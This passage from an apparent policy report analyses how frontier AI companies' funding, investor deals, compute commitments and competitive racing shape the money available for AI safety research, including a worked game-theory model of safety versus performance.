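| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |

In January 2025 investors mainly sold shares in chipmakers, because they worried that AI developers might need far fewer chips if a company could train a leading model for a few million dollars. This worry did not directly concern the AI companies' own value. Cheaper training would have reduced their costs, though it would also have helped their rivals.

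In March 2025, two months after R1's release, OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round at a $300 billion valuation, and in September Anthropic raised $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation. The release of a cheap and capable open-weight model did not drive investors away, although Dean Ball's argument might have suggested that it would.

The episode does not show that investors ignore prices, because OpenAI and Anthropic were also selling much more, so even an investor who cared only about ordinary sales would have had good reason to invest. Among OpenRouter's customers, weekly use of the four leading US developers' closed models rose from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026. Those models' share of the traffic fell from 64% to 23% because use of other models grew even faster.

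The details of funding rounds also make it harder to tell why investors supply capital. Investors may have agreed on the main terms some time before a round is announced. They often receive preferred shares, which carry rights that other shareholders lack, such as being repaid first. An investor with such protection may accept a valuation higher than the company as a whole is worth. Some investors also sell computing to the companies they fund, which gives them another reason to keep those companies growing.

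Kimi K3 is a closer test of the revenue claim because it brought a new competitor to the market for models. It was only moderately cheaper to run than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, costing 29% less on a standard set of tests. Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that depend on their own models and have few other assets, had the heaviest losses. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large businesses in other fields, lost only 0.7% and 1.3%.

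Taboga concludes that a company's exposure depends on what it has besides its models, such as distribution, computing capacity, long-standing customers and legal guarantees. By this standard, Google DeepMind is well protected. OpenAI and Anthropic have more of these advantages than Zhipu AI, but fewer than Alphabet.

Other events may have caused part of the July fall. The war between the United States and Iran flared up again at the same time, investors were already selling chip shares, and many companies were reporting their quarterly results. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares, so their figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where small numbers of traders can move the price.

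Even taken at face value, the fall in the futures would hardly have affected fundraising. To raise $30 billion, OpenAI would have to give up 3.5% of its shares at a valuation of $852 billion, or 3.7% if that valuation fell by 5%.

By the end of September, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, well above the March figure. This was after Kimi K3 and OpenAI's own price cuts, but OpenAI's revenue had also grown by almost half in a single quarter, so investors again had two reasons to pay more.

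*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* covers 47 models released between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open-weight. Shares in US technology companies linked to AI may have done worse around the open-weight releases, but the results are too noisy to be confident. Long-term US government bond yields showed a clearer pattern, rising by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical open-weight release and falling by about the same amount around the typical closed one.

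Higher bond yields can raise the return investors require from shares. For the example company worth $497 billion, raising the discount rate from 15% to 15.1% lowers the value by 1.4%. A drop this small would not stop a funding round. Other news on the release dates may have moved bonds.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that shares with high exposure to AI beat those with low exposure by about 1.1% on average in the days around 29 releases by frontier developers, and by about 0.3% around 36 releases by others. Investors seem to treat frontier progress as good news for companies tied to AI, which fits the idea that they are paying for future abilities. However, the companies in the sample are mostly users and suppliers of AI, not its developers.

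### Anthropic's shares after listing

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 19, 2026, so anyone can see what investors will pay for them on a given day. They closed the first day at about $97, 17% above the offer price of $83. Within a week they had fallen below $83, Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026). By December 4 they had risen to roughly $120, about 45% above the offer price, according to another Fortune article that month.

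API prices cannot easily explain swings of this size in about two weeks. Amazon released Ergo, its cheap open-weight model, on December 1, and three days later Anthropic's shares were far higher than at the offer. A small supply of shares is a likelier cause. At $83 a share, a valuation of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, of which Anthropic and its existing owners sold 980 million, or 5%. With so few on the market, a modest number of eager buyers or sellers can move the price a lot. News about OpenAI, which reportedly faced slowing growth, and changes in the wider market may also have contributed.

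This record is too short to settle whether investors care about API prices, but it helps show that a fall in the share price would do little to limit Anthropic's access to money. To raise another $30 billion, the company would have to sell new shares worth 2% of its value at the offer price, or 1.4% at the December 4 price. Even if its value fell to half of what it was at the offer, it would have to sell only 4%, provided that buyers came forward.

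### What happens to research when capital becomes scarce

Other industries have longer records. In the late 1990s, investors paid very high prices for technology shares, and then the market collapsed. James Brown, Steven Fazzari and Bruce Petersen (2009) studied how this affected research and development (R&D) at US companies in seven high-tech industries, including software, drugs and computing equipment. They counted a company as young for its first 15 years on the stock market.

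The young companies spent an average of 19% of their assets on R&D each year and issued new shares worth 27% of their assets, according to *Equity Financing and Innovation* (Martinsson, 2009). Mature companies spent about 10% on R&D and issued few shares. *Financing R&D and Innovation* (Hall and Lerner, 2009) summarizes the main result, which is that cash flow and share issues both strongly affected R&D at young companies but had little effect at mature ones.

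Privately funded R&D rose from 1.4% of US gross domestic product in 1994 to 1.9%, then declined. *Financing Innovation* (Kerr and Nanda, 2014) reports that Brown, Fazzari and Petersen's estimates imply that changes in the supply of finance to young companies explain about 75% of this rise and decline.

Martinsson repeated the analysis for about 700 European companies. New British companies issued shares worth 103% of their assets at the height of the boom and 41% in 2001. In continental Europe, the figure fell from 70% to 9%. Share issues affected R&D in Britain but not on the Continent, where new companies' R&D followed their cash flow. Whether research budgets depend on investors or customers can therefore vary by place, even within the same industries and years.

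Cause and effect are hard to establish in these studies because a promising discovery can raise both a company's share price and its research spending. Hall and Lerner describe the ideal experiment as giving companies extra cash at random and seeing whether they spend it on research. Nobody has been able to do this, and studies that come close have mixed results. One of them, on US companies that were legally required to put money into their pension funds, found no effect on R&D.

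Cash reserves may explain why such effects are hard to detect. Most R&D spending goes on researchers, who take their knowledge with them when they leave, so companies avoid laying them off in a bad year. *Do Financing Constraints Matter for R&D?* (Brown, Martinsson and Petersen, 2010) tested this on companies in 16 European countries between 1995 and 2007. Young companies often held cash worth two to three times their annual R&D spending. Companies had been spending their reserves to keep research steady, so when the analysis considered only cash flow, finance seemed to make almost no difference to R&D. Once it accounted for share issues and changes in cash reserves, both cash flow and share issues had a substantial effect.

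By this measure, the AI companies have large reserves. OpenAI's cash in March 2026 was four to five times its estimated 2025 research spending, and Anthropic's cash is now about 28 times its estimated research spending for the same year, although both companies have since raised their spending a great deal.

OpenAI most resembles the young companies in these studies, because it pays for most of its research with investors' money. Google DeepMind, which has a large parent company, is closer to the mature ones. Anthropic has become less like the young companies and more like the mature ones as its sales have grown. The comparison is limited because none of the companies studied spent nearly as much as these three, and the studies measure total R&D without separating out anything like safety work.

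A shortage of capital can change the kind of research companies do as well as the amount. Kerr and Nanda cite a study by Nanda and Nicholas, which found that during the Great Depression, US companies in areas with many failed banks shifted from experimental inventions to small improvements. Listing on the stock market may have a similar effect. Bernstein compared companies that went public with others that planned to but withdrew when the market fell. Those that went public produced as many patents as before, but later inventors cited those patents 40% less, which suggests the work was less original. Long-term safety research at a listed AI company could suffer similarly if shareholders press for quick results.

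Investors can also withdraw for reasons unrelated to API prices. Venture capitalists use the term "financing risk" for the danger that a sound project runs out of money because nobody will fund its next stage. The danger is greatest for companies that have to raise money repeatedly, as OpenAI does. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, found that startups first funded in boom times were more likely to go bankrupt, but that those that went public had higher valuations and more patents. They argue that plentiful money itself leads investors to back riskier and more innovative companies.

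If AI companies have benefited from such a boom, their capital could be largely independent of API prices and still be unreliable. Investors could stop supplying it because interest rates rose or because they lost interest in AI. A safety team would then lose its funding, as it would if customers stopped paying, unless the company had enough reserves or sales to keep paying for it.

### Donations held as shares

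Some of the money for safety research comes from donors whose wealth is largely in shares of frontier AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds a large stake in the company. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fortune's October 2026 article on Anthropic's share structure. Not all of this money will go to AI safety, but the sums are large enough that even a small share would matter.

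The value of such gifts rises and falls with the company's value. Suppose a foundation owns shares worth $100 billion and sells 2% of them each year to pay for $2 billion in safety grants. If the share price halves, the same sale brings in $1 billion. The foundation would have to sell 4% of its original shares each year to keep giving $2 billion, which would use them up in 25 years instead of 50.

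Share prices can change sharply in a short time. If one of Anthropic's founders had pledged 100 million shares, the gift would have been worth $8.3 billion at the offer price and about $12 billion on December 4. The difference is at least three times Anthropic's estimated safety budget for 2025.

Donations of this kind often go to outside researchers, who might make up for cuts at the companies. But if falling API prices led investors to value OpenAI or Anthropic less, donors would have less to give just as the company found it more expensive to raise capital. In the example with a 15% chance of a very large profit, the donors' shares would lose only 8% of their value if the ordinary business lost half its value, but 50% if the large outcome did too. A donor can avoid this risk by selling shares early and investing the money elsewhere, but would then have less to give if the company did well.

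## Cloud partners, credits and long-term compute contracts

Several of the largest investors in OpenAI and Anthropic also sell them computing or chips, so these investors can profit from the AI companies' purchases as well as from their shares. In the $122 billion funding round that OpenAI completed in spring 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Companies that sell cloud services or chips therefore committed about two thirds of the money, and they may still have reason to invest when API prices fall.

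### How Amazon's money reaches Anthropic and returns

Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic is the best documented. Amazon (2026) disclosed in its first-quarter accounts that it had paid $8.0 billion between 2023 and 2025 for convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The companies expanded the arrangement in April 2026, and it now works as follows:

1. Amazon paid $5 billion for preferred shares that carry no votes.
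2. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In return it secured up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, measured by the power the chips draw.
3. Amazon agreed to provide up to $20 billion more. None of this was available at first, but a part becomes available each time Amazon delivers an agreed amount of computing.
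4. Anthropic chooses when to draw on the available money. It receives cash and gives Amazon new convertible notes or, now that it has listed on the stock market, ordinary shares.
5. Anthropic pays AWS for the computing it has ordered, and Amazon records the payments as sales.

According to Amazon's accounts, the $20 billion depends on Amazon's own deliveries, so a fall in API prices would not in itself cut off the money. GeekWire's *Amazon doubles down on Anthropic* calls these conditions "commercial milestones," which could be misread as sales targets. The facility stays open until May 2029, 30 months after Anthropic's listing.

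Amazon also had an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later funding rounds, which would reduce the $20 billion by the same amount. It invested $10 billion in Anthropic in the second quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*, so it has probably used the option. Either way, Amazon's investment totals at most $33 billion, about a third of the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend at AWS, so the rest has to come from customers and other investors.

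People often call such payments circular. Suppose a cloud provider invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the provider's computing. The provider gets its $10 billion back as sales, and if the computing costs $6 billion to supply, it has paid $6 billion for $10 billion of shares.

This discount disappears if another customer would have paid $10 billion for the same computing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as AWS installed it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amazon therefore gives up other sales to serve Anthropic now, and would give up fewer if it had idle chips.

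### The main current deals

| Investor | AI company | Date | Investment, $ billion | Conditions | Computing the AI company agreed to buy, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 2023 to April 2026 | 13, then up to 20 | Amazon's deliveries of computing | Over 100, over ten years |
| Amazon | OpenAI | February 2026 | 50 | 35 depended on milestones or a listing, now paid | 138, including 38 from 2025 |
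| Google | Anthropic | April 2026 | 10, then up to 30 | Performance targets | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Several years | Over 13 | Not disclosed | An additional 250, from October 2025 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | November 2025 | Up to 5 | Not disclosed | 30 |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | February 2026 | 30 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | November 2025 | Up to 10 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

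The Google figures come from Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026), and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists the November 2025 commitments. OpenAI (2025) announced the original $38 billion AWS contract, and Amazon announced the contract's expansion by $100 billion over eight years.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI was partly conditional. Amazon owed the first $15 billion on March 31. It could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time, but had to buy them all if OpenAI met certain milestones or listed its shares, according to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026). The obligation would have expired at the end of 2028. GeekWire found that the milestones are redacted in the public version of the contract, and that the $35 billion commitment would have ended if a separate agreement to develop products together had ended.

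PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reported that Amazon had paid the full amount by July 31, although OpenAI had not gone public. Amazon did not explain why. OpenAI had cut the prices of two models the day before. This is weak evidence that strategic investors ignore model prices, because OpenAI may have met a milestone that obliged Amazon to pay. Amazon was also paying a share price set in February, when investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. By September OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so Amazon had good reason to buy at the old price.

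### What each form of support can pay for

| Form of support | Salaries | Computing | Effect of lower API prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash already paid for shares | Yes | Yes | None |
| Cash released in stages | Yes, once released | Yes, once released | Depends on the targets |
| Cloud credits | No | Yes, from one provider | None on credits already granted |
| Leased chips | No | Yes | None, but the payments stay the same |

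Cloud credits are a right to use a provider's computing without paying cash. A safety team can use them to run experiments but not to pay its researchers. Credits may still free up cash for salaries. Suppose the invented company spends 9 on computing, including computing for customers, and 9 on staff and other expenses. It has revenue of 10, and its investors supply the other 8, all in credits. The credits cover 8 of the computing, and the company pays the remaining 1 from revenue. That leaves 9 for staff and other expenses, the same as if the investors had paid in cash.

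Credits become a problem when revenue falls. Suppose price cuts reduce a company's revenue from 10 to 7. If its investors had given it cash, it could cut computing by the full 3 and keep all its staff. With credits, cutting computing saves only 1, because that is all the cash it spends there, and the other 2 have to come from salaries and other costs. A safety team could then lose researchers while it still had plenty of computing power.

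In the best-documented recent deals, cloud partners provide cash. Amazon pays cash when Anthropic draws on its facility, and Google's first $10 billion was also cash. Anthropic can spend this money on researchers, but its AWS contract still requires it to buy an average of at least $10 billion of computing a year.

When investment depends on performance targets, a price cut can reduce a company's capital as well as its revenue. Google will invest a further $30 billion in Anthropic only if Anthropic meets performance targets, which the companies have not described. If the targets concern revenue, lower prices could delay the investment. Suppose 3 of the invented company's 8 in capital depends on revenue of at least 10. A price cut that lowers revenue to 7 reduces gross profit from 6 to 3 and capital from 8 to 5. The spendable budget falls from 14 to 8, and if safety's share of that budget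 stays constant, the safety budget falls from 0.50 to 0.29. If all the capital were unconditional, the safety budget would fall to 0.39.

### Why a cloud provider may keep investing

A cloud provider can gain from API price cuts that hurt model developers if the lower prices lead customers to use more AI, which increases demand for computing. AWS sells access to many developers' models through its Bedrock service. In its second-quarter results, Amazon listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google DeepMind's open-weight Gemma 4 among the models it had added.

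The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (2026) reported in *现金流“烧穿了”！*, citing Amazon's October earnings call, that token use on Bedrock grew almost 17-fold in a year, while the largest US companies' spending there grew almost 7-fold. If all customers' spending grew at the same rate, the average price per token fell by about 60%.

Microsoft receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, including from sales through other cloud providers, so it loses income directly if OpenAI's price cuts do not bring in enough new sales. Nvidia, by contrast, can sell its chips to whoever runs the most popular models, though it also loses if its shares in AI companies fall in value.

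Hosting open-weight models protects a cloud provider's income and makes the provider less dependent on any one developer. If a customer switches from Claude to Gemma on Bedrock, Anthropic loses the sale but Amazon still earns revenue. Jassy expects six to eight leading models of similar quality to coexist within two to three years, and most businesses to use several of them. An investor who expects this can accept the failure of one developer.

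Amazon would find it harder to replace OpenAI and Anthropic as bulk buyers of computing, including for training. AWS had $578 billion of contracted future sales in the third quarter. OpenAI's $138 billion and Anthropic's $100 billion in contracts would make up 41% of that if AWS had yet to deliver nearly all of the computing. Amazon therefore has a strong reason to keep both companies able to pay, even when low API prices reduce their gross profit.

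### What happens if demand for AI is weak

API prices can also fall because customers want less AI than the companies expected. A cloud provider would then sell less computing just as its investments in AI companies lost value.

Amazon could lose a lot of money in that case. D'Innocenzio reports that it plans to spend $220 billion on capital equipment in 2026, mostly on AI data centers. Its free cash flow, the cash its operations generate minus such spending, was minus $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September. At the end of March it owed $203.5 billion in principal and interest on long-term debt.

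Amazon valued its shares and notes in Anthropic at about $74 billion in its accounts at that time, having paid $8 billion for them. PitchBook (2026) estimates that Anthropic would be worth 70% to 81% less than the $965 billion of its May funding round if its gross margin were below 35%. That would put its value between $183 billion and $290 billion, below its February valuation of $380 billion, and Amazon would probably have to report a loss on its stake.

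Amazon could still afford to help. Its operations produced $168.3 billion of cash in the 12 months to September, and its free cash flow is negative only because it is building so much. If it built fewer data centers, it would have cash for Anthropic and OpenAI. But if it cut back because it no longer expected the demand, it would have little reason to invest in either company.

When demand for computing is weak, a provider with idle chips might prefer to offer AI companies credits instead of cash, because the credits would cost it little more than electricity. The companies could then have more computing for safety experiments but less cash to pay the people who design them.

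### What compute commitments do to the rest of the budget

A compute commitment is a contract to buy a set amount of computing over several years. AI companies sign these contracts because data centers take years to build and suppliers want to know that someone will pay for them. The payments usually stay the same even if the company's revenue falls, so any cuts have to come from its other spending.

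Suppose the invented company has a spendable budget of 14 and has committed 10 of it to computing for research, which leaves 4 that managers can freely allocate. If gross profit falls by 3 and nothing replaces it, the company still owes the 10 and has only 1 left to allocate. A 21% fall in the whole budget therefore cuts the part that managers control by 75%.

The effect on safety depends on whether the committed computing includes the chips that safety researchers use. The next table assumes that half of the safety budget pays for staff and half for computing, and that the company spreads the cut evenly across its uncommitted spending.

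| Case | Safety staff | Safety computing | Safety budget | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | – |
| No commitments | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 21% |
| 10 committed, including safety computing | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 38% |
| 10 committed, none of it for safety | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 75% |

The third row is more realistic than the fourth, because a company can usually assign its chips to any project. Even so, the company would lose three quarters of its safety staff while keeping all the team's computing. Managers could avoid this by protecting the safety team's salaries of 0.25, which would leave 0.75 of the remaining 1 for other departments.

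Anthropic's budget looks somewhat like this example. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). This is lower than the $3.6 billion to $5.4 billion estimated from an assumed split of its computing, and it implies a gross profit of $13.9 billion. Kahn puts computing and infrastructure for research at $9.7 billion, or 70% of that gross profit. The true percentage may be lower, because Anthropic's quarterly ratios of computing to revenue imply that computing for research and customers together came to only about $9 billion. Subtracting the $2.4 billion for customers would leave $6.6 billion for research, or 47% of gross profit.

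### The size of the commitments

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known compute commitments, $ billion | 895 | At least 388 | Not disclosed |
| Third-quarter revenue at a yearly rate, $ billion | 68 | 40 | 510 |
| Commitments in years of revenue | 13 | At least 10 | – |
| Spending on computing, $ billion | 70 due within 12 months | 80 due in 2028 | Over 51 on property and equipment in one quarter |

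Rijo reported Anthropic's total from its amended prospectus. A week earlier, Kahn had counted at least $475 billion for cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including leased chips. OpenAI's $388 billion covers only its agreements with Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion). Its total is higher because it also has contracts with other suppliers.

The companies will pay these totals over many years, so the amounts due soon are a better guide to the pressure on other spending. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the $70 billion due over the next 12 months would take all of it. OpenAI's commitments for 2028 are twice its current yearly revenue. Both companies therefore have to keep growing to pay for what they have ordered, and Anthropic acknowledges this in its prospectus.

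Alphabet builds many of its own data centers, including those Google DeepMind uses. It spent about 40% of its third-quarter revenue on property and equipment. It can slow construction if demand weakens, though it will already have ordered some of the equipment.

Some commitments are less binding than their total value suggests. Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI is worth up to $45 billion, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, so it is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. It could also let its short-term contracts lapse. A supplier that owns shares in Anthropic might agree to postpone payments to avoid losing both a customer and an investment, but it would be less able to do so if it had borrowed to build the data centers.

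Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. At the end of June it had $10.8 billion of contracted future sales, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts lower gross profit per token but protect the company if API prices fall further.

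### Debt and leased chips

Lenders, unlike shareholders, can demand fixed payments. If the hypothetical company borrows its 8 at 8% interest and repays it in equal amounts over five years, it owes about 2 a year. With a gross profit of 6, it has 4 left after paying its lenders. If gross profit falls to 3, it has 1 left, whereas it would have kept all 3 if it had sold shares instead. Lenders also look at revenue when deciding how much to lend, so a company whose prices are falling may find it harder to refinance its loans.

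Leased chips create a similar obligation. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt to supply Anthropic with Google's chips, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. A company set up for the purpose would borrow the money, buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic, whose payments would help repay the lenders. The chip company Broadcom would cover some of the loss if the chips were worth less than expected. Nobody had publicly confirmed the deal by June, but Kahn's October figures imply that chip leases accounted for as much as $275 billion of Anthropic's commitments.

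Anthropic's $6.2 billion of ordinary debt is very small compared with its cash, so loans alone do little to tie its spending to revenue. Its leases and cloud contracts do much more, because they commit money raised from shareholders to payments due every year. As long as Anthropic has cash, it can make those payments without cutting safety work. Once the cash runs low, a fall in API prices would affect salaries and other flexible spending much more than if Anthropic paid for computing month by month.

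## What decides the share that goes to safety

Fixed payments limit how much of its budget a company can reallocate, but managers still choose how to divide the rest. A company can cut safety work in a year when it has more money than ever, or protect it in a bad year. At OpenAI, lowering the safety share from 4% to 3.5% would reduce safety spending about as much as losing half its third-quarter gross profit would. At Anthropic, the share would have to fall from 4% to 2.1% to have the same effect.

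Leaders' beliefs, competition, customers' demands, the law and who controls the company all influence the share that goes to safety. OpenAI made the best-known promise to set aside a share in advance.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, for use over four years.

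The promise was for a fixed amount of computing, which would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of computing and promises 20 of them to the team, 5 a year for four years. If the company uses 25 units in the first year and doubles its use each year, the team's share falls from 20% to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, even though the company keeps its promise in full.

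OpenAI reportedly did not deliver even the fixed amount. In May 2024, people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Sutskever left too, and OpenAI closed the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. OpenAI said the change would integrate safety work more deeply into its research. Sam Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

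OpenAI was short of computing power at the time, not money. Microsoft announced a new investment in January 2023, reportedly worth $10 billion, and investors supplied another $6.6 billion in October 2024, five months after the team closed. But in November 2023, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its paid service, because demand exceeded its capacity. Safety researchers were competing for chips with paying customers and with colleagues training new models. More revenue from customers would not have solved this quickly, because those customers would have needed chips too.

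The episode is good evidence that plentiful capital does not guarantee a large share for safety. It is weaker evidence about what happens when capital is scarce, since a poorer OpenAI might have given the team even less.

OpenAI has closed other teams since. In October 2024 it disbanded AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left to work more independently and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready. In February 2026 the company disbanded Mission Alignment, a team of six or seven people who worked on explaining and upholding its mission, and described the change as routine reorganization. OpenAI was raising record sums in both periods, so a lack of money probably did not cause the closures.

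Closing a team does not necessarily reduce safety spending, because its members may do the same work elsewhere in the company. In August 2026, after all three closures, OpenAI accepted an increase of about 20% in computing for safety monitoring. However, a separate team has a leader who can ask for chips and complain publicly if they don't arrive. Once the team's members move to other departments, outsiders find it harder to tell whether the work continues.

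### What leaders believe

Concern about the dangers of AI may lead a company to start safety work, but it does not determine how much the company will spend when other uses compete for the money. In May 2023, Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI announced the Superalignment team two months later and closed it within a year.

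The share also depends on how leaders think AI's dangers can be reduced. Leaders who think the world is safer with their company at the frontier can defend spending on more capable models as a contribution to safety. Anthropic makes a version of this argument when it says that commercial success allows it to study frontier models. A leader who accepts the argument may give safety work a small share of the budget and still believe that the whole budget serves safety.

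The share can also depend on when leaders think safety money is best spent, so two leaders with the same budget and the same concern about AI could choose very different shares. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, which could work on safety, by March 2028. If better AI agents doubled each year how much safety research a dollar buys, a company that waited two years could get four times as much research for $100 million. But if models became dangerous after one year, that research would come too late.

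### Competition between developers

Competition can lower safety's share even if every company would prefer that they all spent more on it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, models several developers that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, while safety lowers the chance of a disaster that harms all of them.

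Write X for the computing a developer uses for safety and Y for the computing it uses for performance. Then:

performance = B × Y^β

safety = A × X^α / performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the computing is. The exponents α (alpha) and β (beta) measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing. If both are 0.5, a developer needs four times the computing to double either result. The exponent θ (theta) measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer spends more on safety.

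The safety figure gives the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster. A safety of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. In the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, so two developers with a safety of 9 have a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of avoiding one. Each developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. The winner receives a prize of 1 if there is no disaster, and everyone pays a cost, d, if there is one. Each developer chooses X and Y to maximize:

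expected payoff = z × w − (1 − z) × d − r × (X + Y)

Here z is the chance of no disaster, w is the developer's chance of winning, and r is the price of computing.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how this can lead both developers to take more risk than either wants. Each developer starts with a performance of 10 and a safety of 9. Either can raise its performance to 12 without spending more on safety, but its safety then falls to 7.5. Each would lose as much from a disaster as the prize is worth, and θ is 1. The table leaves out the cost of computing.

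| Case | Company 1's payoff | Company 2's payoff | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay at 10 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 81% |
| Only company 1 moves to 12 | 0.227 | 0.155 | 79% |
| Both move to 12 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 78% |

Company 1 gains by moving to 12, because its better chance of winning outweighs its own share of the extra risk. Company 2 then does better by following. Both end up worse off than at the start, and the share of their computing that goes to safety has fallen even though neither lost money.

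Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager find that when developers are identical, a higher price of computing raises the chance of avoiding a disaster if and only if θ is greater than α/β. They tested this result on many combinations of parameter values but did not prove it for all of them. When θ is above α/β, developers respond to the higher price by building less capable systems, which are easier to make safe. If a developer doubles both X and Y, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5, safety rises by 19% if θ is 0.5, stays the same if θ is 1, and falls by 16% if θ is 1.5.

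A smaller safety budget therefore does not necessarily mean more danger. Suppose falling API prices forced every developer to halve its computing for both safety and performance. Each developer's safety would rise from 9 to 10.7 if θ were 1.5, but fall from 9 to 7.6 if θ were 0.5. But API prices also fall partly because chips get cheaper, which lets developers buy more computing for both purposes.

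Nobody has measured θ for today's frontier models. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager cite a 2022 study in which language models trained to be helpful and harmless improved at a similar rate as they grew, which would suggest a low θ. But that study looked at harmful answers from chatbots, and controlling an AI agent that works alone for many hours may get harder much faster as the agent improves.

In the model, giving cheap computing to a developer only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely, because the rivals cut safety to keep up. But a subsidy large enough to end the race makes a disaster very unlikely, because the favored developer can then afford to spend heavily on safety. An investor who funds a somewhat more careful company may therefore increase its safety budget and still reduce safety across the industry.

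The model leaves out several features of the AI industry. Computing is the only input, the race has a single round, and no new developer can join. The prize is also fixed, though in practice cheap open-weight models could shrink it. A smaller prize would give each developer less reason to race, but also less to lose if a disaster prevented anyone from collecting it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the reasons for racing into impatience for future gains, the part of the danger that falls on others, and the contest to arrive first. Even a company without rivals could be impatient, so less competition would not remove all the pressure to hurry. The paper cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed, which lowers the share that goes to safety. It also cites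 Fudenberg and Koh, who find that two companies can keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high, and that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and their attitudes to risk did not fully explain what they chose. Executives face far larger stakes and have boards and lawyers to restrain them, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much a real company would cut safety spending. But it is a reason to watch companies that lose their technical lead, even if they have plenty of cash.

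### What customers ask for

Customers pay for safety when unsafe behavior would cost them money. Suppose a business gives AI agents 100,000 tasks a year, and one in 1,000 ends in a mistake that costs $2,000, such as deleted files. The mistakes cost $200,000 a year, so the business would pay up to $100,000 more per year for a model that makes half as many. A developer can recover the cost of this kind of safety work through higher prices or more sales.

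A business customer gains almost nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from using the model to make a chemical weapon, and may lose a little if the filter sometimes refuses harmless requests. Customers' demands therefore favor reliability, privacy and security over protection against disasters that would mostly harm other people. If API prices fall and a company has to justify every expense by its effect on sales, the mix of its safety work may change before the total amount does.

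Customers also have to be able to tell which models are safe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that public assessments of companies' safety plans would help businesses understand the risks of building on a model and help investors judge their exposure. Without this information, a company that spends more on safety cannot easily charge more for it.

### What the law requires

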